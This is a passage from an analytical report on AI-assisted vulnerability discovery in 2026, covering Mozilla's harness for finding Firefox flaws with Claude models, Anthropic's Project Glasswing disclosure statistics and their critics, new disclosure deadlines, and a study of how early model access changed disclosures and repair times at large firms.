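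Mozilla would probably rate Minithumb's crash high on this scale if Firefox used the library to show pictures on web pages. Mozilla's rule almost certainly overstates the danger of some flaws, but it is quick to apply and spares the engineers the long assessments that occupy curl's team. The rule suits a team that can repair every flaw rated high, but a team with time to repair only a tenth of them would still have to work out which ones to choose.

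Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few privileges, so an attacker usually needs two exploitable flaws, one to take over that process and another to escape it. Several flaws in Mozilla's sample are sandbox escapes. To look for them, the model could alter Firefox's code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker had already taken control there.

Ben Asher and colleagues also tested how easily Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the bugs it had found in the first scan. They ran several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. The model produced a working attack in two cases, and both worked only in a test setup without the sandbox.

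### From a suspicion to a released fix

Mozilla had previously used older AI models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to read risky code and report vulnerabilities, but they raised too many false alarms. Newer models could run the program to check whether a suspected vulnerability was real.

After repairing the first batch of flaws that Anthropic reported, the team built a harness, which is software that gives a model instructions and tools. It used Mozilla's existing fuzzing systems. Engineers first watched Claude Opus 4.6 search for ways out of the sandbox and adjusted its instructions. Then they ran many searches at once, each on a temporary virtual machine and limited to one file. They used human judgement and automated signals to choose the files. The core instruction was that this part of the code had a bug, and that the model should find it and build a test case.

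The model runs the test case in Firefox, and the harness screens out false findings by discarding any suspected flaw that the model cannot reproduce. Some tests were elaborate. In one, the model demonstrated a flaw in how Firefox looks up web addresses by imitating a malicious server and making the browser read memory it should not have.

The surviving findings went into shared storage. Mozilla then removed duplicates of known issues, triaged the rest and assigned them for repair. Some people wrote and reviewed patches, while others tested them and managed their release. Anthropic had included draft patches with its first reports, but Mozilla repaired those flaws independently. Once the whole process worked, Mozilla easily replaced Opus with Mythos, which was better at finding bugs, building test cases and explaining the problem.

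Neither Holley nor the engineers say how many suspected flaws the harness discarded, so the model's true positive rate before screening is unknown. They also don't say how much the computing cost, and they are vague about what work Mozilla put off. Holley wrote that the team had worked "around the clock" since February and that others might have to "reprioritize everything else". The engineers mention long days but no delayed features. If the 100 contributors had made all 423 repairs, each would have averaged about four, a lighter load than that of curl's seven-person security team.

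### Has Firefox run out of bugs?

Holley ended the April announcement by writing that "the defects are finite" and predicting that defenders would soon be able to find them all. If Mozilla were close to that point, later releases should contain far fewer fixes.

Later Firefox releases fixed fewer flaws than in April, but still many. Firefox 158 fixed 77 (eSecurity Planet, *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes*, 2026), and Firefox 159 fixed 167 two weeks later (Arghire, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In November, Firefox 160 fixed 99 (窓の杜, *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース*, 2026) and Firefox 161 fixed 110 (OpenNET, *Релиз Firefox 161*, 2026).

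| Period | Security bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 to 30 a month |
| February and March 2026 | 60 to 70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| October 2026, Firefox 158 and 159 | 244 |
| November 2026, Firefox 160 and 161 | 209 |

The autumn figures are about half of April's but at least seven times the monthly rate in 2025. They are slightly too low, because Mozilla also released smaller security updates between the main versions.

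This comparison works only because all the figures count individual bugs. Mozilla had stopped bundling bugs by October, and its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains that every internally found memory flaw now gets its own entry. The CVE count therefore rose from just over 40 in Firefox 150 to 110 in Firefox 161, even though the number of bugs fixed fell by more than two thirds. Firefox 150 fixed about 350 bugs, including those inside its three bundles.

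Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that CVE counts alone are "not a reliable measure of security", since companies don't have to publish CVEs for flaws they find themselves. This also makes browsers hard to compare. Google's Chrome update in the same week as Firefox 159 fixed 52 flaws, about three times as many, but this doesn't show that Chrome is safer.

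The flaws have not become less severe either, at least on Mozilla's scale. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) lists 108 of the 167 as high (65%), 52 as moderate (31%) and seven as low (4%), almost the same shares as for the 271 in April. At curl, by contrast, the team rated most of the recent vulnerabilities low.

As at curl, outsiders keep finding flaws that earlier scans missed. The first 20 entries in the Firefox 158 advisory are all rated high. Mozilla's staff found nine of them and Amy Burnett of OpenAI found six.

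None of this refutes Holley's prediction, which had no date. The decline since April may mean that the easiest bugs are gone, or that Mozilla's engineers have returned to other work. The engineers wrote in May that they had not yet found all of Firefox's old bugs. They planned to scan each change as programmers add it, which should also catch new mistakes. Holley also saw a risk that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case bugs might multiply faster than tools could find them.

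### What a volunteer project would have to do without

Mozilla ran most of the scans itself, so it could slow them down if its engineers fell behind. FFmpeg's volunteers had no such control over Google's Big Sleep. Outsiders also don't set deadlines for the flaws Mozilla finds itself, and the company normally keeps the detailed report private for several months after the fix.

Mozilla's engineers advise every software project to start scanning now, with a simple prompt. A project of two volunteers could do that and would soon have a list of real bugs. But the engineers also say the rest of the pipeline has to fit each project's code and procedures, and theirs took many rounds of adjustment. The volunteers would have to build their own pipeline while also fixing the bugs it found.

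Mozilla can also deliver its repairs directly to users, because Firefox normally updates itself. Minithumb's volunteers depend on the makers of the photo programs to deliver theirs. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly.

Even Mozilla has a gap at this stage, because Firefox's code is public and attackers can read a fix before Mozilla ships it to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the downloadable model GLM 5.3 used such fixes to attack six recent Firefox releases, with about $1,000 of computing. Months earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 had needed the sandbox switched off to attack Firefox. Mozilla's habit of treating every serious memory error as exploitable therefore looks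 less overcautious than it did in the spring. Since September, Mozilla has released a new version every two weeks, so attackers have less time to use a published fix.

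## Project Glasswing: from 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations early access to its strongest models, so they could find flaws in important software before attackers did. Anthropic also uses the models to scan open-source projects itself. Mozilla had engineers ready to repair its own code after similar scans, but other people maintain the projects Anthropic scans. By 2 November, Anthropic's scans had produced 37,966 possible vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had patched 629.

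Both figures come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard, which tracks the open-source scans and excludes anything Glasswing's partners find in their own software.

Some of the flaws the model found were serious. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The model built an exploit that forged the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so an attacker could have run a fake bank site that looked genuine. In May the model rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates as high or critical severity, and the other 73% as medium or low.

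### Where the candidates drop out

A candidate is any crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produces, before anyone has checked it. Six outside security firms reproduce candidates for Anthropic, decide whether they are real, rate their severity and write reports for the maintainers. The May figures below come from a copy of the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) first published on 22 May.

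| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Share in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after this review | 467 | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported without it | 1,129 | 3,225 | |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 71.5% of all reports |
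| Patched | 97 | 629 | 12.4% of all reports |

Nearly two thirds of the 5,087 reports went straight from Anthropic to the maintainers, bypassing the firms, so comparing the total with the 6,009 valid findings doesn't show that 85% of those findings reached maintainers. In May Anthropic said that maintainers had asked for these unchecked reports, but its November wording implies that it now sends some without a request.

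The largest drop is at the first stage, where most candidates are still waiting for review. Between May and November, the firms reviewed 4,476 findings while the models produced 14,947 new candidates, more than three for each one reviewed. The number of unreviewed candidates rose from about 21,100 to 31,600. Invalid findings account for very little of the drop, since the firms rejected only 367.

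Another 4,147 findings passed the review but don't appear among the reports. Anthropic says it has not yet reported many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity. Others are probably duplicates, which count as valid but no longer count as reports.

Maintainers had answered 91% of the reports in May and 71% in November. Anthropic links the number of replies to the growing volume of security reports maintainers receive, though some of the unanswered reports may have been recent. Anthropic counts patches separately and includes a patch even if the maintainers never replied. The patch count doesn't show whether users have installed the patches.

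### Serious flaws first, and a growing remainder

The May figures allow a rough comparison of patch rates for serious and minor bugs. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, of which maintainers had patched 75, or 14%. Of the other 1,066 bugs, they had patched 22, or 2%. Maintainers were apparently giving priority to serious bugs, as a team with more reports than it can handle should. However, the severity ratings for the unchecked reports are the model's own estimates.

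Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches in May. Most reports were still within the 90 days its policy allowed, it was probably missing some fixes projects had released without an advisory, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and it conceded that its model was "adding to an already-overloaded security ecosystem".

The first reason is now much weaker. By November, the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches were for these reports, about 60% of the reports would still be open, unless Anthropic later withdrew many of them or removed them as duplicates. Anthropic said in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covered only bugs that had been patched.

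Reports without a known patch nearly tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458. This is the clearest sign in Anthropic's figures that its scans are adding work faster than maintainers can finish it.

### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

The harshest public criticism comes from VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities and which of them attackers use. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (9 November 2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. That was only 15 more fixes than in early September, although Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since then. He had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

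Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6%, which Garrity called "a staggering failure". But nearly 33,000 of those candidates never reached a maintainer, so nobody had a chance to fix them. The percentage is fair to cite against a company that advertises how many flaws its model finds, though it doesn't measure what maintainers do with the reports they get.

The 217 also comes from a different record, a public ledger that Anthropic keeps alongside the dashboard, with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry contains only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the details from the hash, but anyone can later check published details against it. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also gives the finding's status and severity. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the period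 of secrecy ends.

The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives Garrity's breakdown:

| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The ledger's reported and fixed entries add up to 5,083, four fewer than the dashboard's 5,087 reports. The two records therefore seem to cover the same findings, and the ledger must still list about 412 of the 629 patched ones as reported rather than fixed. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out this discrepancy in *Glasswing* two days after VulnCheck's article. He runs a small AI-assisted vulnerability search that checks every finding before reporting it, so he has an interest in showing that this works better than reporting in bulk.

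Part of the gap may be deliberate. Anthropic's policy was to wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing details, and it may leave the status unchanged until then. But this delay can't explain the whole gap. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) found 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger in early September. By 2 November the 45 days had passed for all 421, yet the ledger showed only 217. Either Anthropic extended the wait for about half of them, or it doesn't keep the ledger up to date. Garrity noted that Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in large batches.

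The two records also show different trends. In the two months when the ledger gained 15 fixes, the dashboard gained 208, about the same pace as over the summer, so Garrity's conclusion that fixes "have stalled" is probably wrong. But outsiders can check the ledger's fixes against published details, while they have to rely on Anthropic's own reporting for most of the others.

The figure of 217 seems too low, since Garrity's own count is 442 CVEs and a CVE usually appears together with a fix. The comparison is loose because a finding can have more than one CVE, as one flaw in the FreeBSD operating system does, and some of the 442 may come from other work by Anthropic's researchers.

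One of the two exploited flaws was in Ghost, a publishing system for websites, and let people without an account read a site's database. Attackers used only two flaws, but that is weak evidence about whether the programme was worthwhile, because a flaw counts as unexploited whether users patched it in time or no attacker wanted it.

### What the duplicates show

The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. Garrity took the increase as proof of his earlier warning that if findings sit in Anthropic's queue for too long, other people find and fix the flaws first.

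Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of the company's own findings. If a finding repeats an issue that was already known, Anthropic withdraws it instead. Any evidence that outsiders found a bug first would therefore be among the 419 withdrawn entries, mixed in with retracted findings and entries that Anthropic replaced after editing the details.

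Better evidence for Garrity's warning is that in September he identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. His *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* mentions an OpenSSL flaw that Aisle had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic's report.

Duplicate reports may be a worse problem for maintainers. Anthropic says many of the duplicates were findings it had already reported, so some maintainers received the same bug from it more than once and had to read both reports to notice. According to Poireault, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports by early October. A month later its total was 3,225, because it had stopped counting the duplicates and some of the withdrawn findings. If most of the duplicates had gone out unchecked, roughly one in three of the unchecked reports sent by early October repeated another.

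### What the 94.2% covers

VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's true positive rate, which rose from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November while duplicates and withdrawals accumulated. Duplicates can't lower the rate because Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside firm confirms it as real, even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers will never fix it. Maintainers may decline to fix a flaw because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code, or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack.

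The firms, which Anthropic chose, make this judgement before the maintainers see the report. Anthropic admits that the firms are sometimes wrong, and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one. Garrity rightly complains that the rate doesn't take the maintainers' later verdicts into account.

The rate also can't be extended to the other 31,600 candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look serious, and the minor ones may contain more mistakes. It excludes the 3,225 reports that did not go through the firms.

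The firms' test may also be easier to pass than the maintainers'. Anthropic describes it as confirming a real vulnerability in one place and a real bug in another. The difference can be large. In a batch of 45 findings sent to curl, 91% were real flaws but only 11% were vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 94.2% may well be compatible with both curl figures.

### Claude's severity ratings

For 1,868 findings in the ledger, Anthropic compares the severity that Claude first assigned with the rating that the outside firms gave after their review:

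| Claude's rating | Firms: critical | Firms: high | Firms: medium | Firms: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

The firms agreed with Claude's rating for 88% of the findings. They lowered the rating 169 times and raised it 56 times. Claude was least reliable when it rated a finding critical. The firms upheld only 56% of those ratings, but they lowered most of the rest by just one level. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, the firms moved only 57 (4%) below high.

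In May, the firms agreed with the model's severity ratings much less often. They had reviewed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and confirmed 1,587 as valid but only 1,094 as high or critical, so 31% of the valid findings fell below high. The models may have improved since, but the later comparison also covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, which excludes most of those the firms have reviewed. Because Anthropic reports the serious ones first, findings that the firms downgraded to low were less likely to be included, so the 88% probably overstates how accurately Claude rates severity.

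Maintainers disagreed with Claude far more often. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic says this is because many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude doesn't know when it scans. For example, curl usually doesn't count a crash caused by a malicious server as a vulnerability.

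Garrity also objects that Anthropic publishes the ratings without the assumptions behind them. As with Minithumb, different assumptions can change the rating of the same code from low to high. A maintainer who receives a "high" rating without those assumptions has to work out what attack was imagined before rejecting the rating.

### OSS Scanner: maintainers do the checking

By October, Anthropic was unlikely to be able to check everything its models found. On 8 October it launched OSS Scanner, the free service that curl later joined, and wrote that it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. The same day, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

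OSS Scanner removes the outside firms from the process. A project that enrols gets a first scan and a bundle of reports by email, straight from the model. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that earlier scans missed. The maintainers decide which findings are real, which are duplicates and how serious they are. Pesoli and colleagues wanted the finder to pay for this work. With OSS Scanner, the finder pays for the computing, and the maintainers do the validation, which they agreed to in advance.

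In return, maintainers get scans that few volunteer projects could afford, with instructions for reproducing each flaw and sometimes a patch. They also hear about a flaw as soon as the model finds it, rather than after it has waited in a queue of more than 30,000. According to Pogorelec, an unchecked finding has no compulsory publication deadline unless Anthropic later validates it and tells the maintainers. Maintainers can tell the scanner how to rate severity, which should help with the inflated ratings, and they can pause the reports or leave.

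Anthropic decides which projects can join using criteria borrowed from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service. The criteria favour established projects that handle data from strangers or that many other projects depend on. New projects usually don't qualify. Minithumb might, if enough photo programs included it and its two volunteers were keeping up with their serious reports. The service doesn't help projects that are already behind, because they still receive reports through the older process.

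Anthropic also offers those projects some help through a fund of Claude credits. TNW (2026) reports that the fund will support patches for widely used projects, automated scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. The credits don't pay for volunteers' time.

The scans also serve Anthropic's business, because large numbers of findings in famous projects are good advertising for its commercial scanner, Claude Security. SecurityWeek reports that the scanner now runs on Mythos 5. Anthropic said in May that customers had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks. VulnCheck has the opposite incentive, because it sells information that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to ignore, and this is worth more if most AI findings seem trivial. Still, Garrity calls AI valuable for finding flaws, and Anthropic publishes the figures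 he uses against it.

### Shorter deadlines from 2027

On 16 November, with thousands of reports still open, Anthropic announced that it would cut the time it gives maintainers from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others. The new limits, set out in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), apply to reports sent from 1 January 2027.

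According to the summary of Anthropic's announcement in IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), Anthropic argues that AI makes rediscovery of a vulnerability more likely and can also help write the fix. The Linux kernel's security list receives about one duplicate report a day, which supports the first claim. The 4,458 reports with no known patch fit less well with the second.

Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator after a maintainer has gone 15 days without replying, instead of 30. Serious flaws that have already passed the old 90-day limit get another 30 days, and from January Anthropic will begin publishing those that remain unfixed. It has not always been strict about its deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were still unpublished after 90 days.

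Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* softens the new limits by letting maintainers who are working on a fix ask for 14 more days. Anthropic also promises to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings. It generally accepts the maintainers' view of a flaw's severity, so a project that lowers a rating from high to medium gains 15 days.

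curl's seven-person security team released the fix for its most serious recent flaw 29 days after the report. That would have met the new limit by one day. Two volunteers with a backlog would probably need the extension, and they would have to read the report within the first month to know that they should ask for it.

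## Large firms with early access: more disclosures without slower repairs

Anthropic's dashboard leaves out whatever Glasswing's partners found in their own software. Many of those partners are among the world's largest technology companies and, like Mozilla, have paid staff to repair what they find. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used public records to study 13 of these partners after they got early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The firms more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and Mosk found no sign that they took longer to repair flaws.

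### Firms with access and firms without

The 13 organisations are IBM, which joined in May 2026, and the twelve launch partners, which include Microsoft, Google, Apple and Anthropic itself. Mosk compared their disclosures with those of 267 Chinese firms, such as Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. Comparing the 13 organisations' disclosures before and after the launch would not have been enough, because the number of published vulnerabilities was rising across the industry.

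The method compares growth in disclosures at firms with and without access. In an invented example, a firm with access goes from 20 disclosures a month to 50, while a barred firm goes from four to five. Disclosures rise to 2.5 times their old level at the first firm and 1.25 times at the second. If the first firm's disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the second's, access doubled them, because 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2. The real comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

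Chinese firms publish under different rules. Since 2021 they have had to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix exists. A constant difference in rules doesn't distort a comparison of growth rates, but a clampdown on disclosure in spring 2026 would have exaggerated the effect of Mythos. Mosk found no sign of a clampdown. After the launch, the number of vulnerabilities that Chinese vendors published themselves rose from 46 to 62 per month. Public data cannot show whether the authorities kept other flaws out of every database.

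Anthropic also bars Russian firms, but they hardly affect the result, since the nine in the sample had only ten published vulnerabilities in that year. As a check, Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, which resemble them more closely. This comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have received Mythos when Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

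### How much disclosures rose

Mosk's main estimate is a rise of about 120%, or 36 more vulnerabilities per firm each month, from an average of 29. Other versions of the comparison give quite different figures:

| Comparison | Estimated rise |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms (main estimate) | 120% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms that Mosk identified by name | 90% |
| Chinese firms, leaving out Google | 100% |
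| Chinese firms, with a method that gives large firms more weight | 210% |
| Chinese firms, after allowing for Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% |
| 26 large firms outside China, up to May | 40% |

Disclosures rose in every version, and tests designed for such small groups indicate that the main result is unlikely to be due to chance. When Mosk applied the same method as if the launch had happened a year earlier, there was no effect.

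It is less certain how much of the rise is due to Mythos. Compared with large firms outside China, which could use public American models when Chinese firms could not, the rise is only 40% and statistically weaker. That comparison covers just the first two months after the launch, so it misses most of the summer's growth. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released publicly in February, also seems to explain part of the 120%. Adjusting for it probably understates the effect of Mythos, because the launch partners were already using Mythos in March.

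The figure of 36 is an estimate for an average firm. The firms' actual disclosures grew faster, from 29 to 116 per firm each month, mainly because of the two largest firms. Between June and September, Microsoft published about 590 vulnerabilities a month, up from 100 before the launch, and Google published about 670, up from 70. CrowdStrike, a security company, published hardly any before or after. The main method gives CrowdStrike as much weight as Microsoft, so it describes the typical firm better than it describes the total number of flaws.

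An outside count, *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos.

### Were the extra flaws minor?

High-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%, more than disclosures as a whole. Mosk counts a vulnerability as high-impact if the damage part of its CVSS score is above the median for all published vulnerabilities. Minithumb's crash would not qualify, since it causes only a partial loss of availability. Half of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities were high-impact before the launch, compared with about 23 of the 36 extra ones a month. Vulnerabilities that an attacker can use over the network, without an account or any help from the victim, also roughly doubled.

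The additional published flaws were therefore not mostly trivial, unlike the scanner findings curl received in November. But companies don't have to publish the flaws they find in their own products. A firm that found ten minor flaws and one serious one could repair all eleven and publish only the serious one. The published records therefore can't show how many minor findings a firm's staff had to sort through.

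The extra vulnerabilities also seem to be new discoveries. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the entry fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of entries that had waited more than three months did not change. Clearing out old reports would have added many entries with long waits. A firm may reserve the number only when a fix is ready, so the time from discovery to publication may be longer than 22 days.

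The firms' own teams found about four of the published vulnerabilities per firm each month before access and 32 afterwards. This increase is the best evidence that Mythos itself made a difference, but it accounts for only about a third of the total rise. Reports credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54 per firm each month, which accounts for more than two fifths of the rise. The remainder came from vulnerabilities whose finders are unknown. Some of the outsiders worked for other organisations with access, but most of the outside reports came from individuals with no stated employer, who presumably had only public tools. The firms would therefore probably have faced many more reports in 2026 even without Mythos.

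### Did repairs slow down?

The Zero Day Initiative, the disclosure programme that gives vendors 120 days, records when it reported each flaw and when the vendor fixed it. Mosk compared repair times for 658 flaws that the programme reported between October 2025 and June 2026. Relative to other vendors outside China, the Glasswing firms became about 28% faster after the launch. With so few flaws, the true change could be anything from about 54% faster to 13% slower, so the data do not establish an improvement, but they make a slowdown of more than about 13% unlikely. A 13% slowdown would add about two weeks to the roughly 110 days these firms typically took before the launch.

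Mosk also looked at the next stage, in which Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu pass fixes on to their users. For vulnerabilities in the Glasswing firms' software, the median time from publication to a distribution's fix stayed at one day. Before the launch, the distributions had fixed 83% of them within 90 days. Mosk can rule out a fall in this share of more than about 11 percentage points, but not a smaller decline that would still be noticeable.

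Up to 2026, the large number of AI findings had apparently not delayed repairs of flaws that people reported in the usual way. The longer series of Zero Day Initiative repair times from Lbath and colleagues helps to show this, because none of the advisories in their sample credits an AI system. The yearly medians in that series ranged from 96 to 119 days.

The latest figure is higher, at 148 days, which is past the programme's deadline. It covers only six weeks and 28 repaired flaws, too few to establish a trend. But slow repairs enter these records late. A flaw fixed in mid-October after 148 days dates from May, about a month after the Glasswing launch. If the summer's much larger volumes caused delays, many would not show up until winter.

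The deadline may also explain the median's long stability better than the workload does. Every yearly median was below the 120-day deadline, the highest by one day. Vendors may schedule these repairs to meet the deadline, in which case a team could become much busier and still finish on time by putting off other work.

Google's Chrome team repairs flaws much faster. According to Lbath and colleagues, its median repair time for outside reports was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and between 36 and 45 days in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Chrome's repairs therefore got faster in the same year that the number of vulnerabilities Google published multiplied. The reports that credit AI may be repaired sooner because they include a working test, or because they are more serious and the team gives them priority, but the medians don't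 show which.

Vendors will soon have less time for some repairs. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that Google's Project Zero has ended the extra 30 days it allowed for users to install a fix. Its deadline will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, whatever the severity of the flaw. One reason is that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year. Before they had Mythos, the Glasswing firms fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days. The new deadlines will expose many unrepaired flaws if the firms were already working as fast as they could, but they can speed up if they were merely working to a 120-day deadline.

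### The flaws that nobody can see yet

A flaw that a firm found in May and had still not repaired in October appears in none of these repair times.

There may be many such flaws. Within a month of the launch, according to a statement by Anthropic that Mosk cites, its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, most of them not yet public. Mosk's estimate of 36 extra disclosures per firm comes to about 470 a month for the 13 firms:

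10,000 ÷ 470 ≈ 21 months

The firms' actual disclosures rose by about 1,100 a month, and at that rate it would take nine months. Neither figure measures the backlog, because Anthropic had also given the model to more than 40 other organisations, some findings may have been false or duplicates, and the firms may have repaired others without publishing them. Still, Mosk accepts that the firms may lack the capacity to repair everything they have found. His result shows that reports from the Zero Day Initiative did not get stuck behind the new findings, unlike the serious reports in the example of the team with ten reports a week and time for eight, but it does not show that the firms kept up with the new findings.

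The records also end when a fix is released. Mosk could not observe whether or when users installed it, so faster discovery and prompt repair may have made the published code safer without yet protecting computers that still run older versions.

### Outside researchers moved to other code

Many large firms pay outsiders for valid reports, but not for flaws the firms have already found. Mosk therefore examined 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one vulnerability in 2024. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there after the launch, relative to researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China and were as likely as before to be active in any given month.

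The decline is small in absolute terms, because most researchers find very few vulnerabilities. It amounts to about one fewer every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their work on the Glasswing firms' code, or about 40 fewer a month in total. Over the same period, the number of published vulnerabilities that outsiders found in those firms' products rose by about 470 a month. Most of the increase came from people who had received no credit in 2024. The departure of experienced researchers therefore gave the firms' triage teams no relief, and the teams had to deal with many more newcomers.

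Some of the 57% may be unrelated to Mythos. The same researchers' output in the Glasswing firms' code was already declining slowly during 2025, perhaps because Mosk had selected them for their activity in 2024 and people rarely stay equally active. If they did move because of Mythos, other vendors gained experienced researchers, which Mosk sees as a benefit beyond the firms with access. Those vendors also have more reports to check, and some have fewer people to check them.

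### A smaller share attacked, but no fewer attacks

Attackers learn about vulnerabilities from disclosures, so more disclosures could lead to more attacks. Mosk dated the first known attack on each vulnerability using two catalogues, one from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and one from VulnCheck. Before the launch, attackers used 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, or about two thirds of its earlier level.

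This sounds like a great success, but the share can fall without preventing a single attack. Suppose a firm publishes 1,000 vulnerabilities, and attackers use 14 of them within a month:

14 ÷ 1,000 = 1.4%

The firm then gets an AI scanner and publishes another 1,200 vulnerabilities, none of which any attacker uses. Attackers still use the same 14:

14 ÷ 2,200 ≈ 0.6%

The share has fallen by about 0.8 points, nearly as much as in Mosk's estimate, although users face exactly as many attacks as before.

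The 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. That number did not change significantly compared with the large firms outside China. The share of the firms' disclosures that attackers used seems to have fallen because the firms disclosed more vulnerabilities overall. Mosk calls this "dilution" and treats even the fall in the share as suggestive, because with only 13 firms the estimates may be less precise than they look. The fall is clear against the Chinese firms when attackers have one month to act but not three, and against the large firms outside China when they have three months but not one.

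The Chinese firms are a particularly weak comparison here. The first evidence of an attack on their products typically appears 175 days after the vulnerability is published, while for the Glasswing firms it typically appears on the day of publication. In the year around the launch, the catalogues list only eight vulnerabilities in the Chinese firms' products that attackers used within three months, compared with 59 for the Glasswing firms.

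The counts are also too small to rule out modest changes. Mosk can rule out a doubling of the number of vulnerabilities attacked over three months, but the data for one month are too imprecise to rule out even that.

### Did the firms find flaws before attackers did?

Zero-days matter most for this question, because attackers are already using them when the public learns of them. The probability that a newly published vulnerability was a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to the large firms outside China. But the number of zero-days did not change significantly, whereas it should have fallen if Mythos had let the firms repair flaws that attackers were about to use.

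The lower share of zero-days again has a simpler explanation. Security teams often discover a zero-day because they notice an attack. A scanner finds flaws by reading code, so most of what it finds will be flaws that no attacker is using, and adding them lowers the share of zero-days almost automatically. Mosk adjusted for the type and severity of flaws but could not adjust for how they were found.

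A real reduction in exploited zero-days could still come later. Attackers had probably developed most of the zero-days they used in mid-2026 before the launch. The Glasswing firms also have only about four exploited zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in half a year. The paper's abstract states that AI helped defenders fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is accurate in that no attacks on the added flaws are known, but it doesn't show that attackers would otherwise have used them.

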